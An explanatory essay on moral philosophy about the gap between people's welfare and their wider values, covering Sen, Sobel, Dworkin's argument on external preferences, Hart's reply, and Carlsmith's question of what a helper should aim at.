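# People's values about the world beyond their own welfare

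## Welfare, and what people value besides it

Welfare, or well-being, is how well a person's life goes for that person. Most people also have values about the world. They want some things as ends in themselves, not for their own benefit, such as the right verdict in a stranger's trial or the survival of a species in a place they will never visit. Moral philosophers and welfare economists have often judged actions by welfare alone. This often makes little difference, since much of what people want is also good for them, but in some cases it reverses the conclusion about an action.

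### A forest that everyone wants to keep

Suppose that a decision about a forest affects two people and nobody else. If loggers clear the forest, each of the two will have a welfare of 6, on some scale that allows comparison. If it stands, each will have 5. Both of them know this, and both prefer that it stand. Perhaps they think an old forest worth having in the world whether or not anyone walks in it. (Leave aside the animals, whose own welfare would need counting too.)

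Suppose a third party decides for them with a welfare-focused target, that is, an aim that ranks outcomes only by how good they are for each individual. The third party adds 6 and 6 to get 12 for clearing the forest, compares that with 10 for keeping it, and clears it, even though both people want it kept. This result doesn't depend on adding up welfare. Clearing leaves each person better off, so a third party who gave extra weight to the worse-off would also clear the forest, as would one who acted only when nobody stood to lose.

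Economists call the reasoning behind that last policy the Pareto principle, under which an option is preferable if it gives someone more utility and nobody less. In *The Standard of Living*, the economist Amartya Sen (1985) observes that the principle would be uncontroversial if individual utilities were the only things that mattered in ranking social outcomes, but he disputes that they are. In the forest case, everyone opposes clearing even though it would make each of them better off.

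The scores already include any suffering people would feel at losing a forest they care about. If the two would grieve for the trees, their grief has already lowered the score for clearing, which is still 6. Sen accepts that disappointment and a sense of failure can reduce a person's well-being, whatever the person was aiming at. But he doubts that the strength of the desire is a good measure of that loss, because the desire was not a desire to avoid disappointment. Someone who cares a great deal about a forest can recover quickly from losing it.

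In *Well-Being as the Object of Moral Consideration*, the philosopher David Sobel (1998) asks readers whether they would rather preserve 10,000 acres of rain forest or get an important boost to their careers. On the common-sense view, a person's choice of the rain forest need not show that it would do more for her own welfare than the career boost. Sobel notes that people also talk as though the rich could vote for progressive taxes because they prefer a more equal distribution to one that serves them better.

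The third party who clears the forest may be acting out of benevolence, which is concern for what is good for others, since clearing it is good for these two. But a benevolent agent can still give no weight to what they value. It is easy to overlook the difference between caring about people's welfare and giving weight to what they value, because a good friend usually does both and seldom has to choose.

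### Three theories of welfare

Whether the forest example is possible depends on what welfare is, and there are three main theories. According to hedonism, a life goes well for someone to the extent that it contains pleasure and not pain. According to the desire theory, also called the preference account, welfare is getting what one wants. According to the third theory, certain goods, such as health, knowledge and friendship, make a life better whether or not the person wants or enjoys them.

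Hedonism is compatible with the example. On this view, pleasures in my own consciousness contribute to my welfare, and the continued existence of trees does not, except through what I feel about it. As Sobel points out, a hedonist can grant that people care about things other than pleasure and claim only that those things are not part of their welfare. But hedonism has problems of its own. Sen describes a person who is poor, exploited, overworked and ill, but whom religion or propaganda has made content, and finds it hard to believe that such a person is doing well.

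The example also holds if welfare consists of a list of goods, so long as the items on the list are part of somebody's life. Sen's account comes close to this theory, although he commits himself to no fixed list. He looks at what he calls functionings, the things a person manages to do or be, such as being well nourished or being able to appear in public without shame. Someone who thinks contact with wild nature is a functioning can add it, and the scores of 5 and 6 will then already include its value. But the existence of the forest, which nobody sees, is not something either person does or is, so the scores don't include it.

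The desire theory is the one that threatens to dissolve the case.

### If welfare is getting whatever one wants

Sobel calls an account of welfare "inclusive" if it treats every all-things-considered preference, whatever the reason behind it, as showing what makes the person's life go better. He thinks decision theorists typically hold such a view, at least tacitly. On an inclusive account, the forest example is impossible. Both people prefer the standing forest, so both are better off with it, and the figures 5 and 6 should be swapped. Total welfare is then higher if the forest stays.

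On an inclusive account, a forest's survival counts as a benefit to people because they care about the forest, and the more they care, the greater the benefit. The account does not imply that their love of the forest is secretly selfish.

The inclusive account has trouble with self-sacrifice, which Sobel defines as deliberately choosing what makes one's own life go less well. Someone who knowingly gives up her health for a political cause has chosen the cause, so she preferred it, all things considered, and on the inclusive account what she prefers is better for her. It follows that she did well for herself, and that she would have sacrificed her welfare by staying at home. We can still say that she lost her health, but not that she knowingly made her life worse for the sake of something else, which is what most people would want to say. Sen similarly complains that economists who read a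 person's utility off her choices confound choosing with benefiting, by "what looks like a definitional trick".

A second problem is that people with moral concerns lose out. Sobel borrows a case from the philosopher Allan Gibbard in which Desdemona and Iago must divide a cake. Iago wants all of it. Desdemona would happily eat the whole cake if the rest would otherwise go to waste, but her first choice is an even split because she thinks that would be fair. If the divider treats the two first choices as two interests and meets them halfway, Iago gets three-quarters and Desdemona gets a quarter.

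The problem gets worse if Desdemona accepts this way of settling what is fair, because she then prefers the quarter share. On an inclusive account, her new preference is her new interest, so the divider must split the difference again, which leaves her with an eighth, then a sixteenth. Her share keeps shrinking until she most wants Iago to have the whole cake. Sobel reports that Kenneth Arrow, a founder of social choice theory, admitted that this kind of problem had always bothered him. Arrow wrote that "penalizing altruists hardly seems reasonable" and that he found it hard to state a coherent position.

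Most philosophers who favour a desire theory have therefore restricted it so that only some desires bear on welfare. Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian, counted what a man desires "for himself - not benevolently for others". Derek Parfit's version counts preferences about one's own life. Mark Overvold proposed that a desire bears on my welfare at a given time only if it is logically impossible for what I want to obtain at that time unless I exist then. My wish to be playing the cello next June passes this test, but my wish that the forest be standing then fails, since the forest can stand without me. Sobel argues that nobody has yet found a convincing way to separate the desires that bear on welfare from the rest. But any version that excludes the wish for the forest brings back the scores of 5 and 6, and so the conflict.

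Sobel presents this as a dilemma for the desire theorist. If welfare includes everything that matters to a person, self-sacrifice becomes impossible and Desdemona loses her cake. If it includes less, it is no longer obvious why others should consider only her welfare when they take her into account. Much of the appeal of promoting people's welfare came from the assumption that this was the same as promoting what they care about.

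His own proposal, the autonomy principle, is to ask each person, suitably informed, which of her concerns should get weight on her behalf. She answers knowing how the procedure will combine her answer with everyone else's, and her answer may differ from the outcome she would pick if the choice were hers alone. For example, someone choosing a film with friends may vote for one film but say she is happy to go along with the majority. Desdemona, once she understood the procedure, could ask for cake and rely on the procedure to divide it fairly. The two people in the forest example could ask for their concern for the trees to be given weight, and the forest would be preserved.

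Sobel concedes that the proposal invites strategic voting. He also does not offer it as a theory of welfare, since someone may want to achieve a goal without help, and so ask others to give it no weight, even though her life will go better if she succeeds. Still, the proposal seems to get both cases right, and neither the inclusive account nor a pure concern for welfare does.

### Sen on well-being, agency and commitment

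Sen approaches the same gap by separating two perspectives on a person, well-being and agency. In *Well-Being, Agency and Freedom*, his 1984 Dewey Lectures, he holds that neither can subsume the other. Well-being concerns how the person fares, and agency concerns what she is trying to bring about, whatever that may be. His example in *The Standard of Living* is a person who fights successfully for a cause at great personal sacrifice, perhaps even of her life. This may be a great achievement of agency without being a corresponding achievement of well-being. In more ordinary cases, people do things for national pride, the glory of a football team or the benefit of a great-aunt, and any effect on their own well-being may be quite secondary.

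Concern for other people sometimes affects one's own welfare directly. In *Rational Fools*, Sen (1977) gives the example of torture. If knowing that others are being tortured makes you sick, that is sympathy, and their suffering makes your own life go worse. If it does not make you feel worse, but you think it is wrong and are ready to do something to stop it, that is commitment. In Sen's first definition, a committed person chooses an act that she believes will leave her worse off than another act open to her.

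Personal cost is the usual sign of commitment, but Sen's fuller definition does not require it. Peacock (2019), in *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy*, works through the texts and concludes that the difference lies in the reason for acting. Take a woman who gives to famine relief and feels better for it. The test is whether she would still have given had she expected to feel no better. If she would, she acted from commitment, and the glow was a bonus. If the prospect of feeling better was what moved her, she acted from sympathy, and Sen is willing to call that in an important sense egoistic. (In *The Standard of Living* he sorts cases by their effect on the agent and not by her motive, so there the same gift might count as one that sympathy could support, whatever moved her to make it.)

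The distinction is not always clear. Sobel objects that being pained by another's pain is often already a moral response, so a strong feeling does not show that one's own welfare is at stake. That seems right about motives, but it matters less for the forest example, which depends on what a welfare-focused target measures. If another's misery makes me miserable, the target reflects this because my score goes down. If I am merely determined that the misery should stop, my score may not change. Sen makes a similar point when he describes moving from agency to well-being as "ignoring 'commitments'". The two people who want to keep the forest even though it would leave them worse off have a commitment in this sense.

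### Four kinds of value about the world

The values that drop out in this way are a mixed lot, and it helps to sort them roughly by what they are about.

Some of these values concern justice. Desdemona wants an even split because it is fair, and the rich voter wants a more equal distribution. A welfare-focused target can capture part of this, for instance by giving priority to people who are badly off, but it can't account for the view that a division was unfair even though it made nobody's life worse.

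Other values of this kind are religious. Peacock mentions a person who helps others in order to live by God's commandments, and whose final aim is therefore neither her own welfare nor theirs. Many believers also hope for a reward, in this life or after it, which is a concern with their own welfare. Their value about the world is what they would still care about if they expected no reward.

Values about nature include the wish that a forest, a river or a species should continue to exist. A sum of welfare omits these values most starkly, because a forest has no welfare of its own to count. Leaving aside the animals in it, the forest can be taken into account only through the values of the people who care about it.

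Other people are different in this respect because their lives can go well or badly. If I want strangers to have enough to eat, a welfare-focused target that includes them will favour feeding them whether or not anyone consults me, so leaving out my wish does them little harm. But people want many things for others besides welfare, such as for them to be free, to keep to the right faith, or to get less than their neighbours. Ronald Dworkin has argued that some preferences about other people's lives should not count at all.

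There are arguments both for considering these values and for leaving some of them out, and which are stronger may depend on who is deciding and for whom. A doctor, an aid agency, a government putting a price on wilderness and the designers of an AI system all act on behalf of people who care about more than their own lives. Each has to decide which of those people's values fall outside their welfare, and whether to take those values into account.

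## Dworkin's argument against counting preferences about other people's lives

The best-known argument for leaving out some of these values comes from the American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin. In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), he discusses utilitarianism, the view that the right decision is the one that produces the most total welfare or, in the version he had in mind, best satisfies people's preferences. He distinguishes personal preferences, which are for one's own enjoyment of some goods or opportunities, from external preferences, which are about which goods and opportunities other people get. Dworkin argues that a government adding up its citizens' preferences should ignore the external ones, because counting them is unfair to people whom others dislike or care less about.

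One person can have both personal and external preferences at once. Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, quotes Dworkin's example of a white applicant to a law school that excludes black students. The applicant may have a personal preference for the exclusion because it improves his own chances of a place, or an external preference for it because he has contempt for black people.

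### The pool and the medicine

Dworkin imagines a town that has to choose between a swimming pool and a theatre. Some of the people who want the pool don't swim. They want it because they approve of sport and admire athletes.

Dworkin gives no figures, but suppose the town has 100 citizens whose preferences are all equally strong. Forty want to swim and 45 want to see plays. The other 15 would use neither building, but they admire athletes and so favour the pool. If the town counts only personal preferences, the theatre wins by 45 to 40. If it counts external preferences too, the pool wins by 55 to 45. The pool would still win if each admirer's preference were only slightly more than a third as strong as a swimmer's, since the 15 together would add more than 5 to the pool's 40.

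Dworkin calls this a form of double counting, because each swimmer benefits from his own preference and from that of somebody else who is pleased when he does well. The theatre-goers lose even though they outnumber the swimmers, because they are less admired. Dworkin thinks the effect is the same if the non-swimmers favour the pool because they find plays immoral.

Going without a theatre is a minor loss, but the same reasoning can decide who gets medical treatment. Suppose a medicine is scarce, and a black patient needs it more than a white patient does. If an official counts only the patients' own preferences, weighted by strength, the black patient gets it. But some citizens who are not ill hold a racist political theory and want the medicine kept for white people. If there are enough of them and the official counts their preferences too, the white patient gets it. Dworkin objects that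 this result is no longer utilitarian by the standard of personal preferences, and that what people receive now depends partly on the "respect or affection" others have for them.

### Adding up people's concern for one another

Concern for others distorts a total in this way only sometimes, and we can use algebra to work out when. Suppose a fixed population of *n* people has total welfare *W* in some outcome, and each person ranks outcomes by her own welfare plus *a* times the total welfare of everyone else. If *a* is 0.1, she gives each other person's welfare a tenth of the weight she gives her own.

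Now add up everybody's scores. Each person's welfare appears once in her own score, and a share *a* of it appears in the scores of each of the *n* − 1 others. So the total is

(1 + *a*(*n* − 1)) × *W*.

The number in front of *W* is the same for every outcome, so as long as it is positive the ranking of outcomes does not change. In the town of 100, if everyone cared a tenth as much about each neighbour as about themselves, the number would be 10.9. The theatre would score 490.5 and the pool 436, in the same proportion as 45 to 40. A government could include this sort of benevolence or leave it out and would make the same choice either way. (This depends on the government's simply adding. If it gave priority to the worst-off, equal concern could matter, because it narrows the gaps between people's scores.)

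If people receive unequal concern, their welfare no longer has equal weight. Each person's welfare has a weight of 1 plus all the concern that other people have for her, and "double counting" loosely describes a weight above 1. Suppose each of the 15 admirers spreads a preference of strength 1 evenly over the 40 swimmers. Each swimmer receives 15/40 of a unit of concern and has a weight of 1.375, which gives the pool its winning score of 40 × 1.375 = 55. The theatre-goers receive no concern and keep a weight of 1.

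The result of such a calculation can look unfair even if nobody in it is a bigot. A woman whose ten relatives each care half as much about her as about themselves has a weight of 6. A man with no family or friends has a weight of 1, so an official would relieve her headache before relieving a pain of his that was five times as bad. Hostility lowers a person's weight, and if enough people wish someone ill, that person's weight falls below zero and the official will treat harm to them as a gain.

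Dworkin's rule can protect generous people as well as despised ones. The algebra shows this if we slightly change the story of Desdemona, who lost her share of the cake because she wanted to be fair. In the new version, she cares about Iago's welfare as much as her own, and he cares nothing for hers. If the divider counts these preferences, his weight is 2 and hers is 1, so her generosity makes her count for less. If the divider ignores what each of them wants for the other, both have a weight of 1.

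Values about things other than welfare, by contrast, can change the result even when benevolence is perfectly equal. Suppose people also care whether a forest stands, and let *V* be the total value they place on its standing, apart from its effect on anyone's welfare. The score for keeping it is then (1 + *a*(*n* − 1)) × *W* + *V*, and *V* does not cancel when the official compares the two outcomes. In the example of the two people and the forest, clearing scored 12 and keeping scored 10, so keeping wins if *V* is more than 2. If each person also cared half as much about the other's welfare as about their own, the scores would be 18 and 15, and *V* would have to be more than 3. *V* can still be zero if some people want the forest gone as much as others want it kept.

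### Hart's objection and Dworkin's reply

H. L. A. Hart, an English legal philosopher, replied to Dworkin in *Between Utility and Rights* (1979), reprinted in Nino's *Rights* (1992). Hart denied that counting external preferences is double counting. An official who includes the 15 admirers counts one preference for each of them, as for everyone else. If anything, leaving them out is undercounting and fails to treat them as equals. They have no personal stake in the choice, so under Dworkin's rule the town decides as though they did not live there.

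Chang agrees that the charge of double counting begs the question, since counting these preferences looks like double counting only to someone who has already decided on other grounds that they should not count. In the algebra, the official counts each preference once, and in doing so counts each swimmer's welfare 1.375 times. Hart and Dworkin disagree about whether preferences or welfare should be counted equally. Regan (1978), in *Glosses on Dworkin*, describes equal concern as counting everyone's preferences equally, and on that reading Hart seems to have the stronger argument.

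Dworkin answered Hart in *Is There a Right to Pornography?* (1981), which he later reprinted as *Do We Have a Right to Pornography?* He said that he had meant the phrase "double counting" to summarise his argument, not to make it. He also thought that Hart was treating preferences like votes. Someone who gives her only vote to a friend has none left for herself, and would have a grievance if an official threw it away. But someone who reports an extra preference to a utilitarian official gives up nothing, because her other preferences still count in full. That is true if the official simply adds up whatever people report. If each person instead had a fixed amount of influence to divide among all her preferences, Hart's complaint would have some force.

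Dworkin then restated the argument with a woman called Sarah. A constitution that counted her preferences twice as much as other people's would plainly be unequal. Suppose instead that the constitution is neutral, but a surprising number of people love Sarah and strongly prefer that her preferences count double. If the government counts these people's preferences, Sarah again gets much more than she otherwise would. Dworkin thinks this defeats equality just as much as writing her privilege into the constitution.

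A utilitarian can reply that the government has only noticed that some people think Sarah matters more and will be disappointed if she gets an ordinary share, without accepting their view. Dworkin answers with the case of a Nazi who wants Aryans to have more of their preferences fulfilled, and Jews fewer, because of who they are. Utilitarians believe that everyone's preferences should weigh equally, so the Nazi's theory of justice must be false and officials should try to defeat it. But if officials must count his preference along with everyone else's, they also have a duty to help fulfil it. Dworkin thinks they can't have both duties. Personal preferences create no such conflict. A utilitarian can be neutral between people who like poetry and people who like push-pin, a children's game, because neither taste implies anything about what others are entitled to.

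Dworkin allows that utilitarianism could count the Nazi's preferences without contradiction if it were only a procedure for choosing a constitution, in which the Nazi and his opponents all have an equal say. But it would then no longer be a theory of what justice requires.

Some critics doubt that there is a contradiction even without this retreat. According to *External Preferences and Liberal Equality* (1994), if the Nazi's theory won the count, it would win on utilitarian grounds, not on the grounds the Nazi claims for it. This may clear the utilitarian of contradicting herself, but it does little to protect the people who lose the count.

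Chang worries instead that the argument excludes too much. If a utilitarian must disregard every preference that comes from a rival theory of justice, that includes the preferences of people who accept John Rawls's theory, which appears to be egalitarian. Dworkin accepts something close to this. Hart had suggested that the "disinterested" preferences of liberals tipped the balance towards reforming England's laws against homosexuality in 1967, and asked whether counting them would have violated anyone's right to equal treatment. Dworkin answers that the reform did not rest on counting those preferences. The liberals argued that the law was unjust, he says, and their case would have been just as strong if hardly any heterosexuals had shared their view.

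Dworkin objects only to treating the fact that people want something for others as itself a reason to do it. Citizens may still bring their moral views into politics. He says that a rule against this would stop a democracy from voting for social welfare, foreign aid or conservation for later generations. An official who thinks foreign aid is just may act on that belief and try to persuade others of it, but under Dworkin's rule she may not use the popularity of aid as an argument that it is just.

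Dworkin's argument assumes that utilitarianism owes its appeal to the way it treats people as equals. Hart thought this was a thin sort of equality, because a theory that gives equal weight to everyone's pleasures and pains may still approve of a society in which a few people are very happy and many suffer, if the total is high enough. Dworkin himself doubted that any familiar form of utilitarianism would prove to be the best political theory, but he claimed that people who rely on it should restrict which preferences they count.

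### What else the exclusion removes

Dworkin's rule excludes prejudice along with all other external preferences, such as a mother's wish that her son be happy or a citizen's wish that people abroad have enough to eat.

Excluding external preferences often matters little. The son's own wish to be happy is already counted, so he loses only the extra weight that his mother's love would have given him. The exclusion matters more when the people who would benefit are not counted at all. If a government adds up only its own citizens' preferences, foreigners and future generations affect the total only through citizens who care about them, and they have no effect if the government ignores that concern. The government could count foreigners and future generations directly. If it neither does so nor counts its citizens' concern for them, its aim is narrower than that of many of its citizens.

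For these reasons several writers have looked for a narrower exclusion. Chang borrows the political theorist Robert Goodin's term "input filters" for rules that exclude certain classes of preference. The economist John Harsanyi proposed a filter of this kind in *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour*. He would exclude only clearly antisocial preferences, such as those that come from sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He reasoned that utilitarian ethics rests on goodwill towards others, so the part of a person that harbours ill will has no claim to be considered, although the person remains a member of the moral community.

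Harsanyi's rule counts the mother's love and the wish that foreigners have enough to eat. It also counts the 15 admirers' preferences, so the town builds the pool. It excludes the preferences of malicious racists when the official allots the medicine, but not every unfair preference is malicious. Chang describes a white man who bears black people no ill will, and may even enjoy seeing them succeed, but who takes more pleasure in the success of other whites. A rule that excludes only malicious preferences would count his. If most of the population is white and feels as he does, white patients will have a higher weight than black patients and may get the medicine.

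The legal scholar Edwin Baker, whom Chang also cites, takes a middle position. He thinks external preferences can properly be counted, but not when they deny the equal worth of persons. This rule excludes the racist theory in the medicine case but allows the mother's love to count. It also seems to allow the preferences of people who admire athletes, unless they think that theatre-goers matter less. Friendly favouritism towards one's own race is harder to classify, since it need not involve any belief about who is worth more.

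Some utilitarians have doubted that any filter is necessary. The philosopher R. M. Hare argued that hateful preferences would never in practice be strong enough to outweigh the suffering of their victims. Chang replies that they don't need to be strong if enough people have them. Suppose a persecution reduces each victim's welfare by 1,000 units and raises each bigot's by one. The persecution raises total welfare if there are more than 1,000 bigots for each victim. Counting the bigots' pleasure at a tenth of its strength only raises the required ratio to 10,000 to one. Chang concludes that a satisfactory rule must exclude such preferences altogether.

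The same difficulty affects a theory that protects victims by giving them rights. Regan sketches a scheme in which a right adds weight to a particular preference, such as the wish to speak freely. Under this scheme, the black patient could have a right to treatment according to need. But if the added weight is finite, the preferences of enough hostile citizens can still outweigh the patient's.

Excluding preferences because of what they are about is a larger departure from utilitarianism than it may seem. Sen and Williams (1982), in *Utilitarianism and beyond*, give the example of Mr A, who does not want to read a certain book but wants even more strongly that Ms B should not read it. In their view, the greater strength of his desire about her reading does not make it morally more important than his desire about his own. Anyone who agrees has given up welfarism, the view that only the amount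 of people's welfare or satisfaction matters in judging an outcome. Chang repeats a comparison of Sen's that makes this departure look reasonable. In one outcome, a government moves wealth from a richer person to a poorer one. In the other, it lets the poorer person enjoy torturing the richer one. Even if each person's utility is the same in both, hardly anyone would think the outcomes equally good.

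Filtering preferences also requires somebody to sort them, which can be difficult. The entry "Preference" in *The Penguin Dictionary of Philosophy* reports that critics have doubted whether there is a clear line between personal and external preferences. A white student may prefer white classmates for his own comfort, which sounds like a preference about his own life, but he may prefer them only because he looks down on black people.

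Dworkin faced the problem himself when he considered pornographic advertising. People who object to it in the street may want to protect their own feelings about sex, may disapprove of those who buy pornography, or both, and he thought our vocabulary for motives was too coarse to separate these. As a compromise, he allowed restrictions that rest on mixed motives as long as even the people they restrict would not consider the damage serious. He thought a rule sending customers to special shops could pass this test.

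### Preferences that are not about anyone's life

The wish that a forest should stand doesn't fit either kind in Dworkin's 1977 division, because it concerns neither the person's own enjoyment nor the assignment of goods to others. *What is Equality? Part I* (1981) divides preferences into three kinds. Personal preferences are about one's own experiences and situation. Political preferences are about how the community's goods and opportunities should go to other people. Impersonal preferences are about things other than anyone's life or situation, such as the advance of science or the survival of a beautiful place that the person will never see. Dworkin was asking whether governments should aim to make people equal in welfare and, if so, which preferences would be relevant, but the division is useful more widely.

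The distinction between political and impersonal preferences separates values that an exclusion of "external" preferences tends to treat alike. The wish for a fair distribution is political, and so is the racist's wish about who gets the medicine. The wish that a species survive is impersonal. Religious values can be either, since wanting a shrine to stand is impersonal, but wanting one's neighbours to keep the right faith is political because it is about their lives.

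The argument from equality does not extend easily to impersonal preferences. In the algebra, unequal concern changes the weight of each person's welfare, and Dworkin objects to this on behalf of the theatre-goers and the black patient. Love of a forest adds a separate term and leaves those weights unchanged. Suppose a logger would lose his job if the forest were kept. Counting other people's love of the forest may be bad for him, and he may reasonably complain about how much he loses. But he does not lose because they think that he matters less or that logging is a contemptible way to live.

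Dworkin's discussion of censorship supports this reading. He imagines that literature of every kind turns out to cause crime, and that a government bans most pornography but spares Shakespeare and the Bible because their literary and cultural value outweighs the crime they cause. He holds that this choice does not violate the right of moral independence, his name for a right not to suffer disadvantage merely because others think one's view of how to live is ignoble or wrong. The government is judging the worth of the books, not of the people who read them. He warns that officials might use a judgment about books to hide a judgment about readers. The same could happen with forests, if people who say they love the trees mainly want to get rid of the loggers.

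Dworkin might still object to counting people's love of a forest as data. On his view of political argument, the official should ask whether the forest is worth keeping, not how many people think so. But the only two people with a stake in the forest both think it is worth keeping. If the official overrules them because she has no opinion of her own about forests, it is hard to see whose equality she is protecting. Dworkin says rights become necessary as a separate element in political theory when a decision injures some people for the sake of the community as a whole. But if the forest stands, each of the two willingly gives up one unit of welfare.

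Chang offers a way to build this into a theory of fairness. He states the Pareto principle in terms of preferences, so one outcome is better than another if everyone prefers it. (If the principle refers to welfare alone, it favours clearing the forest, as before.) He would give the preference version priority and consider fairness only where people's preferences conflict and fairness protects someone willing to invoke it. The forest would then stand, because neither person has a complaint. The black patient does have a complaint, and the rule excluding racist preferences is meant to protect him.

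### What a helper should care about

Dworkin's argument is about governments, which can force people to comply and owe equal concern to everyone they govern. Whether the same limits apply to someone who only wants to help is a separate question.

Suppose a woman asks a friend to spend a weekend with her planting trees in a wood that neither of them will visit again. If he agrees, he is not dividing scarce goods among rivals, and he gives nobody's preferences extra weight at someone else's expense. He also doesn't have to be neutral between her and the other people he might have helped that weekend. Dworkin's reasons for ignoring some of her preferences therefore don't seem to apply to him. If she asked him to help drive a family out of the neighbourhood, he should refuse because of what it would do to the family. He would have the same reason to refuse if she wanted their house for herself.

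The argument regains much of its force when one helper has to choose among many people. Suppose a charity has one scholarship and two applicants who would benefit equally, only one of whom is popular in their village. If the charity gives weight to what everyone in the village wants, the popular applicant will win, for the same reason that Sarah does. The worry is much greater when the decision is about whose life to save, as when researchers ask the public to vote on whom a driverless car should spare. A charity can avoid the problem by ignoring what the villagers want for particular applicants. It can still give weight to their wish to keep the village's old chapel, since this wish does not favour one applicant over the other.

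## Helping someone who cares more about the world than about their own life

A friend who spends a weekend planting trees with a woman could have taken her to the seaside instead, which she might have enjoyed more. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers how to make choices like this in a 2021 essay for people who devote part of their lives to helping others, including strangers. He asks whether they should aim at what is good for the people they help or at what those people want. He finds serious problems with both answers, but thinks the problems with the first are less serious.

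### The cruise and the utopia

Carlsmith imagines that someone wants to help him. She can either send him a ticket for a luxury cruise or raise by 5% the chance that humanity one day creates a utopia, which he will never see. He asks for the second. If she sends the ticket anyway, for his own sake, he will be angry, even though he would rather have it than nothing.

On most theories of welfare the cruise is better for Joe, so a helper who aims at his welfare will send the ticket. But a helper who aimed at everybody's welfare would choose the utopia whatever Joe thought, because it would be very good for the people living in it. The conflict therefore arises only if the helper counts only Joe's welfare.

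Carlsmith's second case avoids this problem. Sally wants pleasure for herself, and Bob mostly wants pleasure for Sally too. A helper can give five units of pleasure to each of them, or nine units to Sally and none to Bob. A helper who thinks welfare is pleasure gives them five each, because the total is 10 rather than 9. Sally and Bob are both angry when they find out, and Carlsmith stipulates that further reflection would not change their minds. The choice affects nobody else, so only the helper prefers the outcome.

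### Two tables that look alike

Carlsmith thinks the helper has confused two ways of describing people, or has picked the wrong one. Each can be pictured as a table with a row for every person and a column for every possible outcome. One table records how much each person would prefer each outcome if she were well informed and had thought it over (her idealized preferences). The other records how good each outcome is for her. The tables are easy to confuse because they have the same layout, but they are certain to match only if everyone is entirely selfish.

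Carlsmith doesn't put numbers on Bob's preferences, but suppose Bob gives three-quarters of his concern to Sally's pleasure and a quarter to his own. The two tables then look like this:

| | Five units each | Nine units for Sally |
|---|---|---|
| **How good it is for each** | | |
| Sally | 5 | 9 |
| Bob | 5 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 9 |
| **How much each prefers it** | | |
| Sally | 5 | 9 |
| Bob | 5 | 6.75 |
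| Total | 10 | 15.75 |

Bob's 6.75 is three-quarters of nine. More generally, if a fraction *s* of his concern goes to Sally, he scores the equal split at 5 and Sally having all nine units at 9*s*, so he prefers the second option whenever *s* is more than five-ninths.

Dworkin would point out that adding up the preferences gives Sally's pleasure a weight of 1.75 and Bob's a weight of 0.25. The weights are unequal, but it is hard to see who could complain, since Bob loses his five units because of what he himself wants, while the theatre-goers lost their theatre because other people admired swimmers. Bob and Sally also both prefer that Sally get the nine units, so the case for giving them to her doesn't depend on adding up preferences.

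Filling in the table of preferences mostly requires facts about people, although facts about what they would want after ideal reflection are hard to get. Filling in the table of welfare also requires judging which facts bear on a person's good, and hedonists and their rivals disagree about that.

Carlsmith illustrates this with the paperclip maximizer, a thought experiment from discussions of AI risk. The maximizer, often called Clippy, is an imagined AI system whose only aim is for the world to contain as many paperclips as possible. To deal with Joe, Clippy would need to know what Joe would pay for, fight for or trade, but it would not need a theory of Joe's self-interest. Nor would it need a theory of its own self-interest, because it is not making paperclips for its own benefit or anyone else's.

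### Whose will the helper follows

Carlsmith objects that helpers who aim at welfare impose their own will on the people they help. He means this to apply to every theory of welfare except the one that equates it with getting whatever one would want on reflection. The objection therefore covers hedonism, lists of goods, and desire theories that count only desires about one's own life. He compares such a helper to Johnny Appleseed, a folk hero who planted apple trees across America, and imagines him planting them for farmers who would rather have had something else. A grandmother does much the same if she gives Billy a guide to wildflowers when he wants an Xbox.

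The seriousness of the charge depends partly on whether there are objective facts about what is good for people. If there are, and the helper knows them, she can say she is following them rather than her own taste, and her disagreement with Bob is a familiar one about paternalism. But Carlsmith is writing mainly for subjectivists, who think that what a person has reason to do depends on what that person would want on reflection. A subjectivist helper has no such facts to appeal to, so if she decides that pleasure is good for Bob, she is relying on an attitude of her own that Bob doesn't share.

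Sobel makes a similar complaint without relying on subjectivism. He imagines a waiter who asks what you want to eat, and you ask for the salad. The waiter then asks what you would want if health were not a concern, and you say ice cream. He brings the ice cream and denies imposing his own views, because you said ice cream. A helper who consults only the desires that bear on your own welfare treats you in much the same way. She acts on a real preference of yours, but you never agreed that she should set the others aside.

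"Imposing" may seem a strong word for giving someone a cruise. Carlsmith concedes that people usually prefer this sort of help to no help, since nearly everyone wants pleasure and friendship to some degree. The helper gives the recipient something he wants, but not what he wants most. The word fits better when the recipient can't refuse. Carlsmith has met people who believe that, side effects aside, they would be obliged to push him into an experience machine, a device that supplies a lifetime of pleasant illusions, however much he objected. A rule against force would protect him from this, whichever theory of welfare is correct. He could still make the milder complaint that the helper ranks her gifts by her standard instead of his.

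There is also a practical reason for caution. Carlsmith treats the presents he would like in ordinary life as a separate question, and says it is hard to give to someone's ideals in a way they would really prefer. If a friend guesses wrong about those ideals, the gift doesn't help a cause the person cares about, and it isn't a treat for them either.

### Giving everyone what they want

The obvious alternative is to copy the numbers from the table of preferences into the table of welfare and help people get whatever they would want on reflection. Joe gets his better chance of a utopia, Sally gets nine units and Billy gets the Xbox. Carlsmith finds this attractive, and some of the standard objections don't trouble him much. It erases the distinction between self-interest and altruism, but drawing that distinction caused the problem with Bob.

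Carlsmith isn't much worried by paradoxes either. In one, a life goes badly if its owner's preferences are frustrated, and a man wants his life to go badly. If he gets his wish, his life is going well, so he hasn't got it. In another, everyone in a city of saints wants only whatever ranks highest when everyone's preferences are combined, so there is nothing to combine. Carlsmith thinks these puzzles resemble the liar paradox and come from letting preferences refer to preferences, which creates difficulties even before anyone asks how much preferences matter.

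Carlsmith is more patient than most philosophers with preferences that seem worthless. He imagines a man who desperately hopes that somebody will add a tennis ball to a faraway box, and who will never know whether anybody has. Carlsmith would be happy to add the ball, but he is less sure that he would give up as much to do so as he would to help someone flourish in a more usual way.

Carlsmith would make Clippy a few paperclips if it were conscious and lay awake at night longing for more. If Clippy has no consciousness or emotion, and is only a mobile factory running clever software, he loses most of his interest in helping it. But the proposal was that preferences matter because they are preferences. The factory still has some under a loose enough definition, and thermostats and forest fires do under a looser one. A helper who adds that only conscious beings count is again relying on a standard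 of her own.

Beings who don't yet exist raise a further problem. Suppose a helper has enough steel for 1,000 paperclips and could use 100 paperclips' worth to build Clippy, which would then make the other 900. Clippy would want paperclips to exist and wouldn't care who made them, so the best thing she can do for Clippy is to make all 1,000 herself and never build it. If she takes this reasoning seriously, she owes something to every possible agent that wouldn't mind never existing. Those agents have every possible ranking of outcomes, including the reverse of each one, and Carlsmith can't tell whether their preferences cancel out exactly or add up to something much stranger.

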